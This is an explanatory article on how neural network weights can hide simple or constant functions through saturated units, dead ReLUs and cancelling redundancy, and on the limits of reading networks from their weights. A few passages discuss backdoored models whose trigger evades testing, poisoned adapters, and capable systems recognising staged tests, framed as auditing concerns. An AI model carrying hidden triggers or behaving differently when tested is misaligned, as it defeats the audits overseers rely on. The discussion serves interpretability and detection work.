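# Obfuscated computation in neural network weights and the limits of reading trained networks directly

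## What does it mean to read a network from its weights?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, similar parts called units or neurons. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes that stand for pieces of text, and produces other numbers. How it does this depends on its architecture, which is the number of units and how they connect, and on its weights, a long list of numbers usually set by an automatic training procedure. The small image classifiers that Ahmed (2026) trained for an experiment in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* had about 125,000 weights each, while large language models have billions.

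Reading a network from its weights means working out what it does by inspecting the weights, without running it on any inputs. This is hard because the weights can look intricate even when the network computes a simple function, sometimes one that returns the same number for every input.

### Units, layers and activation functions

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, its bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation:

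$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

The unit then applies an activation function to $z$ and passes the result on. Biases count as weights too, because training adjusts both. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 1 has a pre-activation of 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 for inputs of 4 and 1, and −1 for inputs of 0 and 1.

One of the most popular activation functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

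$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

It leaves the pre-activation of 1 as it is and turns the −1 into 0. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1:

$$\tanh(z) = \frac{e^{z} - e^{-z}}{e^{z} + e^{-z}}$$

Both functions have flat stretches (ReLU below zero, tanh nearly so at either end), and a unit whose pre-activation never leaves a flat stretch is saturated: its output barely changes with the input. Softmax works on a whole group of numbers at once:

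$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax function's outputs are positive and sum to 1, so classifiers commonly use it as a last step to turn a score for each class into a probability. Scores of 4 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.982 and 0.018.

Units form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers between the network's input and its output are the hidden layers. Without activation functions, the network would be easy to read but of very little use. It would reduce to a single linear map, because multiplying by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying once by their product.

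In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the difficulty of tracing a computation through the weights to activation functions. With ReLU, for example, a weight of 3 on the connection leaving a unit has an effect only when that unit is on, which depends on the input and on every weight upstream. Pearce and colleagues avoided this problem by studying layers that, unlike those in most networks, multiply the outputs of two linear maps and have no activation function. They could then analyse the weights with ordinary linear algebra.

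### The weights are not the function

Mathematicians write a network as $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the weights. Given the architecture, $\theta$ completely determines $f$, but many different lists of weights give the same function.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) calls two networks isomorphic if their outputs agree on every possible input, and describes two changes that preserve the function of any ReLU network. The first is to reorder the units in a layer, moving their connections with them. The second is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, the unit above could have 5, −20 and 10 instead of 0.5, −2 and 1 if its outgoing weights were divided by ten, so a weight's size is not a reliable guide to its importance.

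A network's outputs often determine a great deal about its weights. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and each unit contributes a boundary in the space of inputs where that unit switches between off and on. For a unit in the first layer, the boundary is a flat plane whose equation determines the unit's weights up to a constant factor. Boundaries from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones, and the amount of bending determines the weights in between. Rolnick and Körding proved that, under certain conditions on how these boundaries meet, one can recover almost any ReLU network from its boundaries, up to reordering and rescaling. Their algorithm, which only queries the network for outputs, recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

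But a unit that never switches on has no boundary. Its weights don't affect the outputs, so no amount of querying will reveal them. They still appear in the network's list of weights and look like all the others.

### Outputs, activations and weights

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They cite a comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The comparison also helps to sort the evidence a researcher can collect. Watching a network's outputs on chosen inputs is like using the program. Recording its activations, the values its units take while it processes an input, is like stepping through the program with a debugger. Inspecting the weights is like reading the code. (Ahmed, who gave a language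 model the weights of his classifiers as text and no means of running them, calls that task "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation".)

Research on activations dominates the field, according to Pearce and colleagues, and has produced more than research on weights. This raises the question of why researchers should study weights at all.

One reason to read weights directly is that studying outputs or activations requires somebody to choose inputs. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about CLIP, a model that matches images with text. An earlier method ran a large image collection through CLIP and described each attention head (a component that moves information between parts of an image) by the concepts that best fit the head's activations. These descriptions inherit any biases in the collection. Gentile and colleagues instead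 split each head's weight matrix into its main directions and matched those directions to words without using any images, and one direction matched shades of green.

Testers may also not think to try the inputs that matter. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) argue in *Weight Oracles* that methods based on outputs or activations cannot easily find a backdoor unless the investigator already has the trigger. Running more tests is of limited help because some outputs are so improbable that random sampling would never produce them. Wu and Hilton (2024) study such outputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

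*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gives an example of how knowing a network's internals could reduce the sampling needed to estimate its behaviour. Suppose a network gives a certain output only when three independent conditions all hold, each about once in a million inputs. They hold together about once in 10<sup>18</sup> inputs, so someone who sees only the outputs needs roughly 10<sup>18</sup> samples to estimate the rate. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate the rate of each separately and multiply, which takes about 3 million samples. The example assumes the conditions have already been found, which is the hard part. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest to improve estimation algorithms for networks with random weights, so the method is still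 some way from the models people use. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, adds that capable systems in particular may recognise a staged test, in which case the tester learns little even from a well-chosen input.

A more practical reason to read the weights is that it does not require running the model. An auditor may not want to run a model from an unknown source, or may lack the hardware. Kabra and colleagues cite detectors that flag poisoned adapters (small sets of add-on weights for a larger model) using only statistics of the weights.

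All this comes at a price, and Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, show what it is. They work with transcoders, simplified stand-ins that researchers train to imitate a layer of a language model, and whose parts ("features") tend to be easier to interpret than units. The influence of an earlier feature on a later one is a product:

$$\text{influence} = \underbrace{\text{activation of the earlier feature}}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{\text{strength of the connection}}_{\text{depends on the weights}}$$

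A feature's effect on another feature depends on how active it is and how strongly the two are connected. The weights give only the strength of the connection, and a strong connection from a feature that never activates has no effect. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that weights alone can mislead for this reason. They use the weights to propose which words should activate a feature, then run the model to check.

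### Complicated weights, complicated functions and rare exceptions

A network's computation is obfuscated when its weights look much more complicated than the function they compute. Someone may have made them look that way on purpose, but it can also happen by accident during training.

A network with one input and two hidden ReLU units is enough to show it:

$$f(x) = 3.7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-2.1x - 0.4) \;-\; 5.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.3x - 1.9) \;+\; 0.6$$

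These seven numbers have no obvious pattern. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, both pre-activations are negative, so both units output zero and $f(x)$ is 0.6. In that range, six of the seven numbers contribute nothing to the output. Redundancy can have a similar effect in larger networks, when units duplicate one another or cancel out.

This is different from a network whose weights look complicated because the function is complicated, though the two are easy to confuse. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle for which the trading firm published all of a network's weights. The network has about 2,500 layers of weights and mostly computes MD5, a standard procedure that scrambles a text into 16 bytes. MD5 is intricate, and its designers meant it to be hard to run backwards, so it is unsurprising that a network computing it looks complicated.

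The same puzzle also shows how a network can look constant under test and not be. After the scrambling, the last layers compare each of the 16 bytes with a target value built into the biases. Writing $d$ for the difference between a byte and its target, they compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(d-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d) + \mathrm{ReLU}(d+1)$$

which equals 1 when $d$ is 0 and equals 0 for every other whole number. The final unit adds up the sixteen results and subtracts 15, so it fires only if all sixteen bytes match. Sixteen bytes can take about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> different values. If MD5 spreads its results evenly, somebody typing in random strings will see 0 every time, for as long as they care to go on, and could reasonably conclude that the network always outputs 0. In fact it outputs something else when the input is the right pair of lowercase English words with a space between them.

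This is the distinction that matters to an auditor. "It always outputs 0.6" completely and correctly describes the toy network for inputs between 0 and 1. But "it always outputs 0" misses the puzzle network's only purpose, even though it is right on nearly every test. A description of a backdoored network can miss the backdoor in the same way.

Reading the weights helped with only part of the puzzle. The student whose solution Jane Street recounts found the target bytes in the biases of the second-to-last layer, and random testing would not have revealed those bytes. But he recognised MD5 by running strings through the network and comparing its activations with the output of known procedures, and he found the two words by trying a large word list.

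### Constant on which inputs, and how nearly?

The toy network outputs 0.6 for all inputs from about −0.19 to about 1.46, but it outputs −3.04 at $x = 2$ and 6.89 at $x = -1$. So the claim "this network is constant" is neither true nor false until we specify the input domain, the set of inputs the claim is about. For an image classifier, the natural choice may be all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a layer in the middle of a network, the domain is the set of outputs the earlier layers can produce, which is much harder to specify.

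A claim about almost all inputs requires a probability distribution over inputs, not just a set of them, because "almost all" depends on how likely each input is. Wu and Hilton define their problem relative to a formally specified input distribution. The choice of distribution can matter enormously. Typing random strings into Jane Street's puzzle is hopeless. But if a list of 100,000 words contains both of the right ones, a random pair from that list has about one chance in 10 billion of being correct, which is still tiny, but a computer can try every pair.

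There is also the matter of how nearly constant is constant enough. A tanh unit never becomes exactly flat: at a pre-activation of 5 its output is about 0.99991, and it creeps towards 1 forever after without arriving. The claim therefore needs a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A function $f$ is constant on a domain $D$ to within $\varepsilon$ if there is some number $c$ such that

$$|f(x) - c| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D$$

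The tolerance has to apply to the network's output. It is tempting to check each unit, find that it hardly moves, and replace it with a constant, but a large outgoing weight can blow the remaining movement up again. A limit in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) makes this precise. As the bias $b$ of a tanh unit grows, the unit's output approaches the constant 1, and yet

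$$e^{2b}\,(\tanh(t+b) - 1) \longrightarrow -2e^{-2t}$$

With $b = 5$, the unit's output changes by less than 0.0001 as the input $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying by $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) enlarges that change, so the result goes from −2.00 to −0.27.

Whether a network counts as constant also depends on which output we mean. Suppose a two-class classifier's scores range from (4, 0) to (8, 0) over the domain. The first score varies by 4, but the softmax probability of the first class only ranges from 0.982 to 0.9997, which is within 0.01 of a constant, and the predicted class never changes.

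How do saturated units and redundant weights make a simple function look complicated, and how can we prove that this has happened? Are there networks that no method can simplify? Does this kind of obfuscation occur in ordinarily trained networks, and can language models recognize the simple function when they read the weights as text? How far should we trust interpretability methods, and the weights themselves?

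## How can saturated units make complicated weights compute a constant?

A saturated unit's output barely changes, so we could delete the unit and add its output, multiplied by its outgoing weights, to the biases of the next layer. If every unit in a layer is saturated and no connection skips the layer, the network's output is nearly constant, however complicated the weights before that layer are.

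To tell whether a unit is saturated, we need the range of its pre-activation. For a first-layer unit whose inputs can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the lowest possible pre-activation is the bias plus all the negative weights. This occurs when the inputs with negative weights are 1 and the others are 0. The highest is the bias plus all the positive weights.

### A worked example with three tanh units

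Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and three hidden units:

$$h_1 = \tanh(3x_1 - 2x_2 + 7)$$
$$h_2 = \tanh(-4x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 6)$$
$$h_3 = \tanh(2x_1 + 5x_2 + 4)$$
$$y = 1.7h_1 + 2.3h_2 + 0.9h_3 - 0.3$$

For $h_1$, the lowest pre-activation is 7 − 2 = 5 and the highest is 7 + 3 = 10. The same sums for the other units, with outputs rounded to five decimal places, give:

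| Unit | Pre-activation | Output | Contribution to $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 5 to 10 | 0.99991 to 1 | 1.69985 to 1.7 |
| $h_2$ | −10 to −4.5 | −1 to −0.99975 | −2.3 to −2.29943 |
| $h_3$ | 4 to 11 | 0.99933 to 1 | 0.89940 to 0.9 |

Adding the lowest contributions and subtracting 0.3 gives −0.00076, and doing the same with the highest gives 0.00057. So the thirteen weights keep $y$ within 0.001 of zero for every allowed input. These bounds are slightly wider than the true range because no single input produces all three lowest contributions, or all three highest, at once. At the four corners of the domain, $y$ ranges from −0.00058 at (0, 0) to 0.00041 at (0, 1).

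The last four weights determine the constant, since 1.7 − 2.3 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 0. Changing the 1.7 to 1.8 would move $y$ by 0.1 everywhere. Changing the 3 in $h_1$ to −1 looks like a much bigger edit, but it would move $y$ by less than 0.0012 because the pre-activation would still be at least 4.

Outside the domain, the function is not constant at all. At (−3, 0) the pre-activations are −2, 6 and −2, so all three units have changed sign:

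$$y \approx 1.7(-0.964) + 2.3(1.000) + 0.9(-0.964) - 0.3 \approx -0.51$$

At (−4, −5), $y$ is about 2.77. Points like this never occur if the inputs are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. But many people rescale their data to have a mean of zero before training. Negative inputs are then common, and the bounds above don't apply to them.

### Sigmoids, ReLUs, clamps and attention

The logistic sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, is a shifted and stretched tanh that runs from 0 to 1. It flattens more slowly than tanh, so a sigmoid unit needs a pre-activation of 10 to be as saturated as a tanh unit at 5. A unit saturated near 0 contributes almost nothing to the next layer, while a unit saturated near 1 in effect adds its outgoing weights to that layer's biases.

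ReLU is flat only for inputs of zero or less. If a unit's highest possible pre-activation is zero or less, the unit is dead and always outputs zero. If its lowest possible pre-activation is above zero, the unit is always on and outputs its pre-activation unchanged. An always-on unit is linear, which makes the network simpler than it looks but doesn't make the output constant.

If every unit in a layer is dead, the network's output is constant, because the next layer receives only zeros. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) calls this a dead layer, and a single one makes the whole network dead. The output is zero if the later biases are zero, and otherwise can be any constant.

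A clamp limits a number to a fixed range, for example with $\min(\max(z, 0), 1)$. Its output is exactly constant when $z$ is below 0 or above 1, whereas a sigmoid's output still changes slightly at the extremes. A unit whose $z$ is always below 0 or always above 1 therefore gives the same output for every input.

In a language model, attention can saturate too. For each position in a text, an attention head gives a score to every position it can look at, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of information from those positions. If one of $n$ positions beats all the others by a gap of at least $g$, its softmax weight is at least

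$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-g}}$$

Suppose that the words contribute between −2 and 2 to each of an attention head's scores, and the first position always gets an extra 14. The first position's score then exceeds every other score by at least 10, so with 100 positions it receives at least 99.5% of the weight, whatever the text is. The calculation behind the scores may be elaborate, but it barely affects the head's attention weights.

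An attention head's output can vary even when its attention pattern is fixed. If every text begins with the same marker, a head that always attends to the first position outputs nearly the same thing each time. But a head that always attends to the previous word has an output that varies with that word.

### Why training often fails to undo saturation

Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. For an incoming weight $w_i$ of a tanh unit with pre-activation $z$ and outgoing weight $v$, the gradient of the error $L$ is

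$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\; v\; \bigl(1 - \tanh^2(z)\bigr)\; x_i$$

The factor in brackets is the derivative of tanh. It equals 1 at $z = 0$, about 0.07 at $z = 2$, and about 0.00018 at $z = 5$. So when a unit is saturated, the weights that could bring it out of saturation barely change, even if the network's error is large.

For example, suppose $h_1$ starts at a pre-activation of 5, only its bias changes, $\partial L/\partial y$ stays at 1, and the learning rate (the number that scales each step) is 0.01. Lowering the pre-activation from 5 to 2 would take about 160,000 steps, and going from 2 to 0 would take only about 460 more.

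The outgoing weights still learn normally, because their gradient is $\partial L/\partial y$ times the unit's output, which is close to 1 or −1. A network whose tanh units are all saturated can therefore learn which constant to output. Its error will fall for a while as it approaches the best constant, and someone watching only the error could mistake this for real progress.

A dead ReLU unit is harder to train than a saturated tanh unit. Its output and derivative are both exactly zero, so neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights receive any gradient. Optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients, can help a saturated tanh unit but have no effect when the gradient is zero. A single dead unit may revive if training changes the layers before it, but if the whole layer is dead, no gradient reaches those earlier layers either.

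### How ReLU units die

Units can be dead before training even starts. Take a ReLU network with one positive input, zero biases and independent random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Each unit is off with probability ½, so a layer of $n$ units is entirely off with probability $2^{-n}$. The chance that at least one of $L$ layers is dead is

$$1 - (1 - 2^{-n})^L$$

With three units per layer, the formula gives 74% for 10 layers and 99.9% for 50. With ten units per layer, it gives about 1% and 5%. The formula does not apply exactly to real networks, which have more inputs, but it shows why deep, narrow networks are at risk. *A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that under existing random initialisation methods, death becomes certain as depth goes to infinity. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially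 Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) found that one alternative initialisation scheme made the problem much rarer without eliminating it.

This problem also affects shallower networks. *Data Topology-Dependent Upper Bounds of Neural Network Widths* (2023) reports that networks with three or four layers and a ReLU or maximum operation at the end often had a constant output from the start, and it excludes these cases from its analysis. Excluding failed networks is sensible, but it may mean that constant networks are more common in practice than in published results.

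Training can kill units as well. According to *Synaptic Stripping* (2023), perhaps the most common cause is a large weight update, due to a high learning rate or to momentum (a method that carries part of each step into the next). One large update can push a unit's pre-activation below zero for all the data, and the unit then receives no gradient to push it back. Such units tend to die early in training and stay dead.

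Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In layers without skip connections, units were generally on less than half the time by the end of training, and this fraction tended to fall from the first layers to the last. Their mathematical analysis of a single unit found that it can die however its weights are initialised. But a unit that is on for 20% of inputs is not dead, and a wide layer can lose many units and still compute something complicated. These results show that some weights may do little or nothing, but they do not show that the output is constant.

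### When a saturated unit is a switch

Saturation can also make a computation clearer. For example, a unit might compute $\tanh(x - 0.5)$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. Adding 10 to the bias gives $\tanh(x + 9.5)$, which is almost exactly 1 throughout that range, so the output carries almost no information about $x$. Multiplying the original weight and bias by 1,000 instead gives $\tanh(1000x - 500)$, which is also saturated for nearly every input. But its output is almost exactly −1 below 0.5 and almost exactly 1 above it, so it shows whether $x$ is above 0.5.

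*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes a real switch of this kind. Kundu asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to repair a small network that was failing to drive a simulated car up a hill. The model's edits turned one hidden unit into $\tanh(1000v)$, where $v$ is the car's velocity and ranges from −0.07 to 0.07. The output is beyond ±0.995 whenever the speed is above 0.003, so the unit is saturated over about 96% of the range. The sign of its output still indicates which way the car is moving, and the repaired network pushes in that direction. After the repair, the car reached the flag in at least 99.9% of test episodes, up from none.

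A small gradient is therefore poor evidence that a unit does nothing. At a velocity of 0.01, the derivative of $\tanh(1000v)$ with respect to $v$ is about 0.000008, so nudging the input there would make the output seem not to depend on it. The range of the pre-activation is better evidence. For this unit it runs from −70 to 70 and crosses zero, whereas for $h_1$ in the earlier example it stays between 5 and 10.

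Likewise, an attention head may put 99.5% of its weight on a single position in each text, but if that position depends on the words, the head is performing a nearly discrete lookup.

### Saturated units in networks with feedback

The networks described so far pass information in one direction. In a recurrent network, units also feed back into one another, so whether one unit is saturated can depend on whether the others are. Randall Beer analysed this for networks of sigmoid units whose activity changes continuously over time. In *Saturation Probabilities of Continuous-Time Sigmoidal Networks*, Beer and Daniels (2010) built on that analysis to calculate how likely saturation is when the weights are random.

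Beer and Daniels classify each unit as permanently off, permanently on or active by comparing its bias with the range of inputs it can receive. For example, a unit might have a weight of 2 on its connection to itself and weights of 3 and −5 on connections from two other units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Its input from those two units then lies between −5 and 3. Under this rule, the unit is off if its bias is below −5, on if its bias is above 5, and active in between.

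Saturation can then spread. Suppose this unit's bias is 2, which makes it active. If the neighbour with the weight of −5 is permanently off, that connection contributes nothing, and the threshold for being permanently on drops from 5 to 0. The unit is then permanently on, which may fix the status of others.

Beer measures a network's effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of units still free to vary after removing those that end up saturated regardless of the starting state. A network of $N$ units has $N^2 + 2N$ parameters, so a ten-unit network has 120. If eight of its units are permanently saturated, in the long run it behaves like a two-unit network with eight parameters. If all ten are, it settles into the same state wherever it starts.

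The probability of this was hard to calculate even for small networks. Beer's earlier method needed more than 250 million four-dimensional integrals to find the chance that a four-unit network has no active units. Beer and Daniels's method needs 30 one-dimensional integrals, according to their formula.

This may not carry over to trained networks, for two reasons. The probabilities are for weights drawn uniformly at random, which is not how training sets them. The definition of saturation is also fairly loose. For units with a self-weight below 4, Beer and Daniels place the upper boundary where a straight-line approximation of the sigmoid reaches 1, but the real sigmoid is only at about 0.88 there. They call the exact choice "somewhat arbitrary".

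### Saturated policies in reinforcement learning

Saturation in trained tanh networks is best documented in reinforcement learning, where a network called a policy learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, policies often end with a tanh that keeps each action between −1 and 1.

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, 2021) investigated why some training runs fail completely while others with the same settings succeed. They trained an agent 40 times on each of five simulated control tasks. In a task where a figure learns to walk, the average size of the actions stayed close to 1 throughout the failed runs, and the policy's gradients were small. Every run seemed to start in this state, but most later left it.

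Bjorck and colleagues traced the problem to overly large pre-activations. Their most effective remedy was to rescale the vector entering the policy's last layer to a fixed length. Together with other changes, this cut the average standard deviation of results across 21 tasks to less than a third, which supports the idea that saturation was a cause of the failures, not just a symptom.

An average action size near 1 shows that the failed policies' actions were extreme, but not that the policies had become constant. A policy that always outputs 1 has that average, and so does one that switches between −1 and 1 depending on its input.

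Policies of the second kind exist. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a popular training method that rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023) reports that without this reward, SAC learned a "bang-bang" policy on a simulated standing task, jumping between extreme actions. Ordinary SAC policies can also be heavily saturated. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) sampled actions from a working SAC policy whose performance had stabilised, and 46.4% of them were on the flat parts of the tanh curve, where the derivative was below 0.05.

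Most of Bjorck and colleagues' runs recovered from this kind of saturation. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) calls it irreversible once a high learning rate has pushed the weights far enough, because the gradients vanish, but that seems too strong as a general rule. To prevent saturation, *VRL3* (2022) penalises a policy when its pre-activations exceed 5 in magnitude, and reports that this is effective. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) adds a gradient that bypasses the tanh derivative, but reports a negative result.

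By contrast, Kundu's car policy behaved constantly before its repair, but the cause is uncertain. The network had 4,547 weights and two hidden layers of tanh units. Kundu had trained it with a short-sighted reward for moving right, and it pushed right at every step, never reaching the flag in 1,024 episodes. In one of its diagnoses, Claude attributed this to the output layer, whose biases favoured pushing right. Kundu didn't measure whether the hidden units were saturated, so they may have varied without changing the winning action. Confirming that saturation had fixed the output would require measuring both the range of each unit's pre-activation and the network's outputs over the same inputs.

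### A clamp that switches or blocks

Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, shows how the same component can be a switch with one set of weights and an obstacle with another. He gave language models the source code of 20 unpublished puzzle games and asked them to choose the architecture and weights of networks that could play the games. Their networks use clamps for logic. For instance, $1 - \min(\mathrm{ReLU}(x), 1)$ computes "not $x$" by turning 0 into 1 and anything 1 or larger into 0.

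Lehmann then took one design for each game from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, replaced its weights with random ones, and tried to train it. In 9 of the 20 networks, at least 99% of the weights received no gradient on any of the game screens he checked. He attributes this to an early clamp that was "inactive everywhere". He presumably means that the clamp was stuck on a flat part, since a clamp blocks gradients only there.

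The trained versions solved 1% of episodes on levels held back for testing, while the same designs with Astra's own weights solved 89%. The trained versions also solved 1% of the levels they trained on. The same training methods reached 90% and 96% on those levels with a different architecture that Lehmann had designed, so the methods did not cause the failure.

The blocked clamps explain only part of this failure. One more network was numerically unstable from the start. The other ten had neither problem, but the overall average of 1% means that they also did very badly. Lehmann measured gradients and success rates but did not measure whether the outputs were constant. If a network has a route from input to output that avoids the clamp, its output can still vary even when nearly all its weights are stuck.

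## How can redundant weights hide a simple function?

A network can also be constant when its units vary over almost their whole range, because their contributions cancel. Take a network with one input and three tanh units:

$$y = 2\tanh(3x+1) + 5\tanh(-3x-1) + 3\tanh(3x+1)$$

None of these weights is zero, and no unit is saturated. As $x$ goes from −1 to 1, the first unit's pre-activation goes from −2 to 4 and its output from −0.964 to 0.999. But $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so the middle term equals $-5\tanh(3x+1)$ and

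$$y = (2 - 5 + 3)\tanh(3x+1) = 0$$

This is exactly zero for every $x$, whereas the earlier saturated three-unit network was only close to zero, and only on its input domain.

The cancellation is more fragile than the saturation. Changing the 5 to 5.1 gives $y = -0.1\tanh(3x+1)$, which is no longer constant. Changing the first 3 to 3.1 moves $y$ by up to about 0.08. The saturated network's output hardly changed after a much larger change in an incoming weight.

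Adding up the range of each term worked for the saturated network but fails here. For $x$ between −1 and 1, it only shows that $y$ lies between −9.82 and 9.82, because it ignores that all three units depend on the same quantity.

### Units that add nothing

Write $\varphi$ for any activation function and $z$ for a pre-activation. Two units with the same incoming weights and bias are duplicates, and one unit can do the work of both:

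$$a\,\varphi(z) + a'\varphi(z) = (a + a')\,\varphi(z)$$

The two units cancel if $a' = -a$. The formula also works in reverse, so a unit with an outgoing weight of 5 could be split into two with outgoing weights of 2 and 3, or of 1,000 and −995. The large weights in the last pair look important, but only their sum affects the network's output.

A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero contributes $0 \cdot \varphi(z) = 0$, whatever its incoming weights are. A unit whose incoming weights are all zero outputs the constant $\varphi(b)$, which we can move into the next layer's biases, as with a saturated unit.

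Tanh allows one more simplification, for units whose incoming weights and biases are exact negatives:

$$a\tanh(z) + a'\tanh(-z) = (a - a')\tanh(z)$$

### Sussmann's theorem

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that this list is complete for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states the result for a network with one input and $h$ hidden units:

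$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i)$$

The network is reducible if at least one of these conditions holds:

- $a_i = 0$ for some unit
- $b_i = 0$ for some unit
- $(b_i, c_i) = (b_j, c_j)$ for two different units
- $(b_i, c_i) = (-b_j, -c_j)$ for two different units

Sussmann showed that a network is reducible exactly when some network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. He also showed that if two irreducible networks compute the same function, their weights differ only in the order of the units and in the signs of some units' weights. Flipping the signs of $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ together leaves the function unchanged. An irreducible network with $h$ hidden units therefore has $2^h h!$ equivalent versions, which is 48 for three units and about 3.7 billion for ten.

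A constant function needs no hidden units. So if a tanh network with one hidden layer is constant for every input, it must be reducible, and it stays reducible until no units are left. Its units can therefore cancel only in ways that these reductions remove.

The theorem also extends to several inputs, so it applies to the saturated network. That network meets none of the conditions for reducibility, so removing even one of its three units must change the function somewhere, although a constant could replace all three with almost no error on the domain we cared about. Being nearly constant on a domain doesn't imply being reducible, or vice versa.

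*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives a fast algorithm for checking these conditions and finding the smallest equivalent network. It first moves the contributions of units with $b_i = 0$ into the output bias, then flips signs so that every remaining $b_i$ is positive. Next, it groups units with the same $(b_i, c_i)$, adds up each group's outgoing weights, and deletes any group whose total is zero. In our example, all three units belong to the group (3, 1) and the total is 2 − 5 + 3 = 0, so the algorithm deletes all three. Sorting the units first makes the running time proportional to $h \log h$, so even a network with millions of units would be manageable.

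Reducible networks also have much more freedom in their weights. The equivalent versions of an irreducible network are isolated points, but Farrugia-Roberts proved that any two equivalent versions of a reducible network are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function stays the same. The path uses a spare unit, whose outgoing weight is zero. We can change this unit's incoming weight and bias until they match another unit's, then gradually transfer that unit's outgoing weight to the spare one, which leaves the original unit spare. If the function needs at most half of the available units, seven segments are always enough.

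### Almost redundant is harder to detect

Exact matches have probability zero among weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Farrugia-Roberts argues that reducible networks may matter anyway. Training does not pick weights at random, and a network whose weights are close to reducible computes nearly the same function as a smaller one.

He measures this with the proximate rank, the smallest number of hidden units we could reach if we first moved every weight by at most $\varepsilon$:

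$$\mathrm{prank}_\varepsilon(w) = \min\{\mathrm{rank}(u) : \|u - w\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here $\mathrm{rank}(u)$ is the number of units in the smallest network equivalent to $u$. He gives a quick algorithm that goes through the units one by one, adding each to an existing group if it is within $\varepsilon$ of the group's first member. This can miss possible merges. Suppose two units have the same bias, outgoing weights of 1 and incoming weights of 3 and 3.15, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The algorithm keeps them apart because they differ by 0.15, but moving both incoming weights to 3.075 would let us merge them.

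Finding the true minimum is much harder. If we plot each unit's $(b_i, c_i)$ as a point on a plane, we can merge a group of units when a square of side $2\varepsilon$ covers their points, so the best grouping covers all the points with as few squares as possible. Farrugia-Roberts proved that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most a given number is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network.

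This result is probably less discouraging than it sounds for an engineer with a particular network to simplify. The proof arranges the units so that finding the best grouping amounts to solving a logic puzzle, and Farrugia-Roberts points out that networks in practice may be much easier to simplify. People routinely find good approximate answers to other NP-complete problems.

A more practical limitation is that many simple networks are not close to a reducible one. For example, the saturated network's output is already within 0.001 of zero on its domain, but turning it into a network that needs no hidden units would require changing at least one weight by 0.9, because no smaller change removes the third unit.

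### Cancelling ReLUs and layers that do nothing

Sussmann's conditions are not enough for ReLU networks. Two mirrored ReLU units don't cancel but can add up to a straight line, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$. Two such pairs can then cancel each other's slopes:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) = x - (x - 1) = 1$$

No two of these four units are duplicates and none is dead, but the output is 1 for every $x$. A search for matching units would miss this redundancy. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), mathematicians have completely classified the redundancies of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, including groups of units that combine into a linear function.

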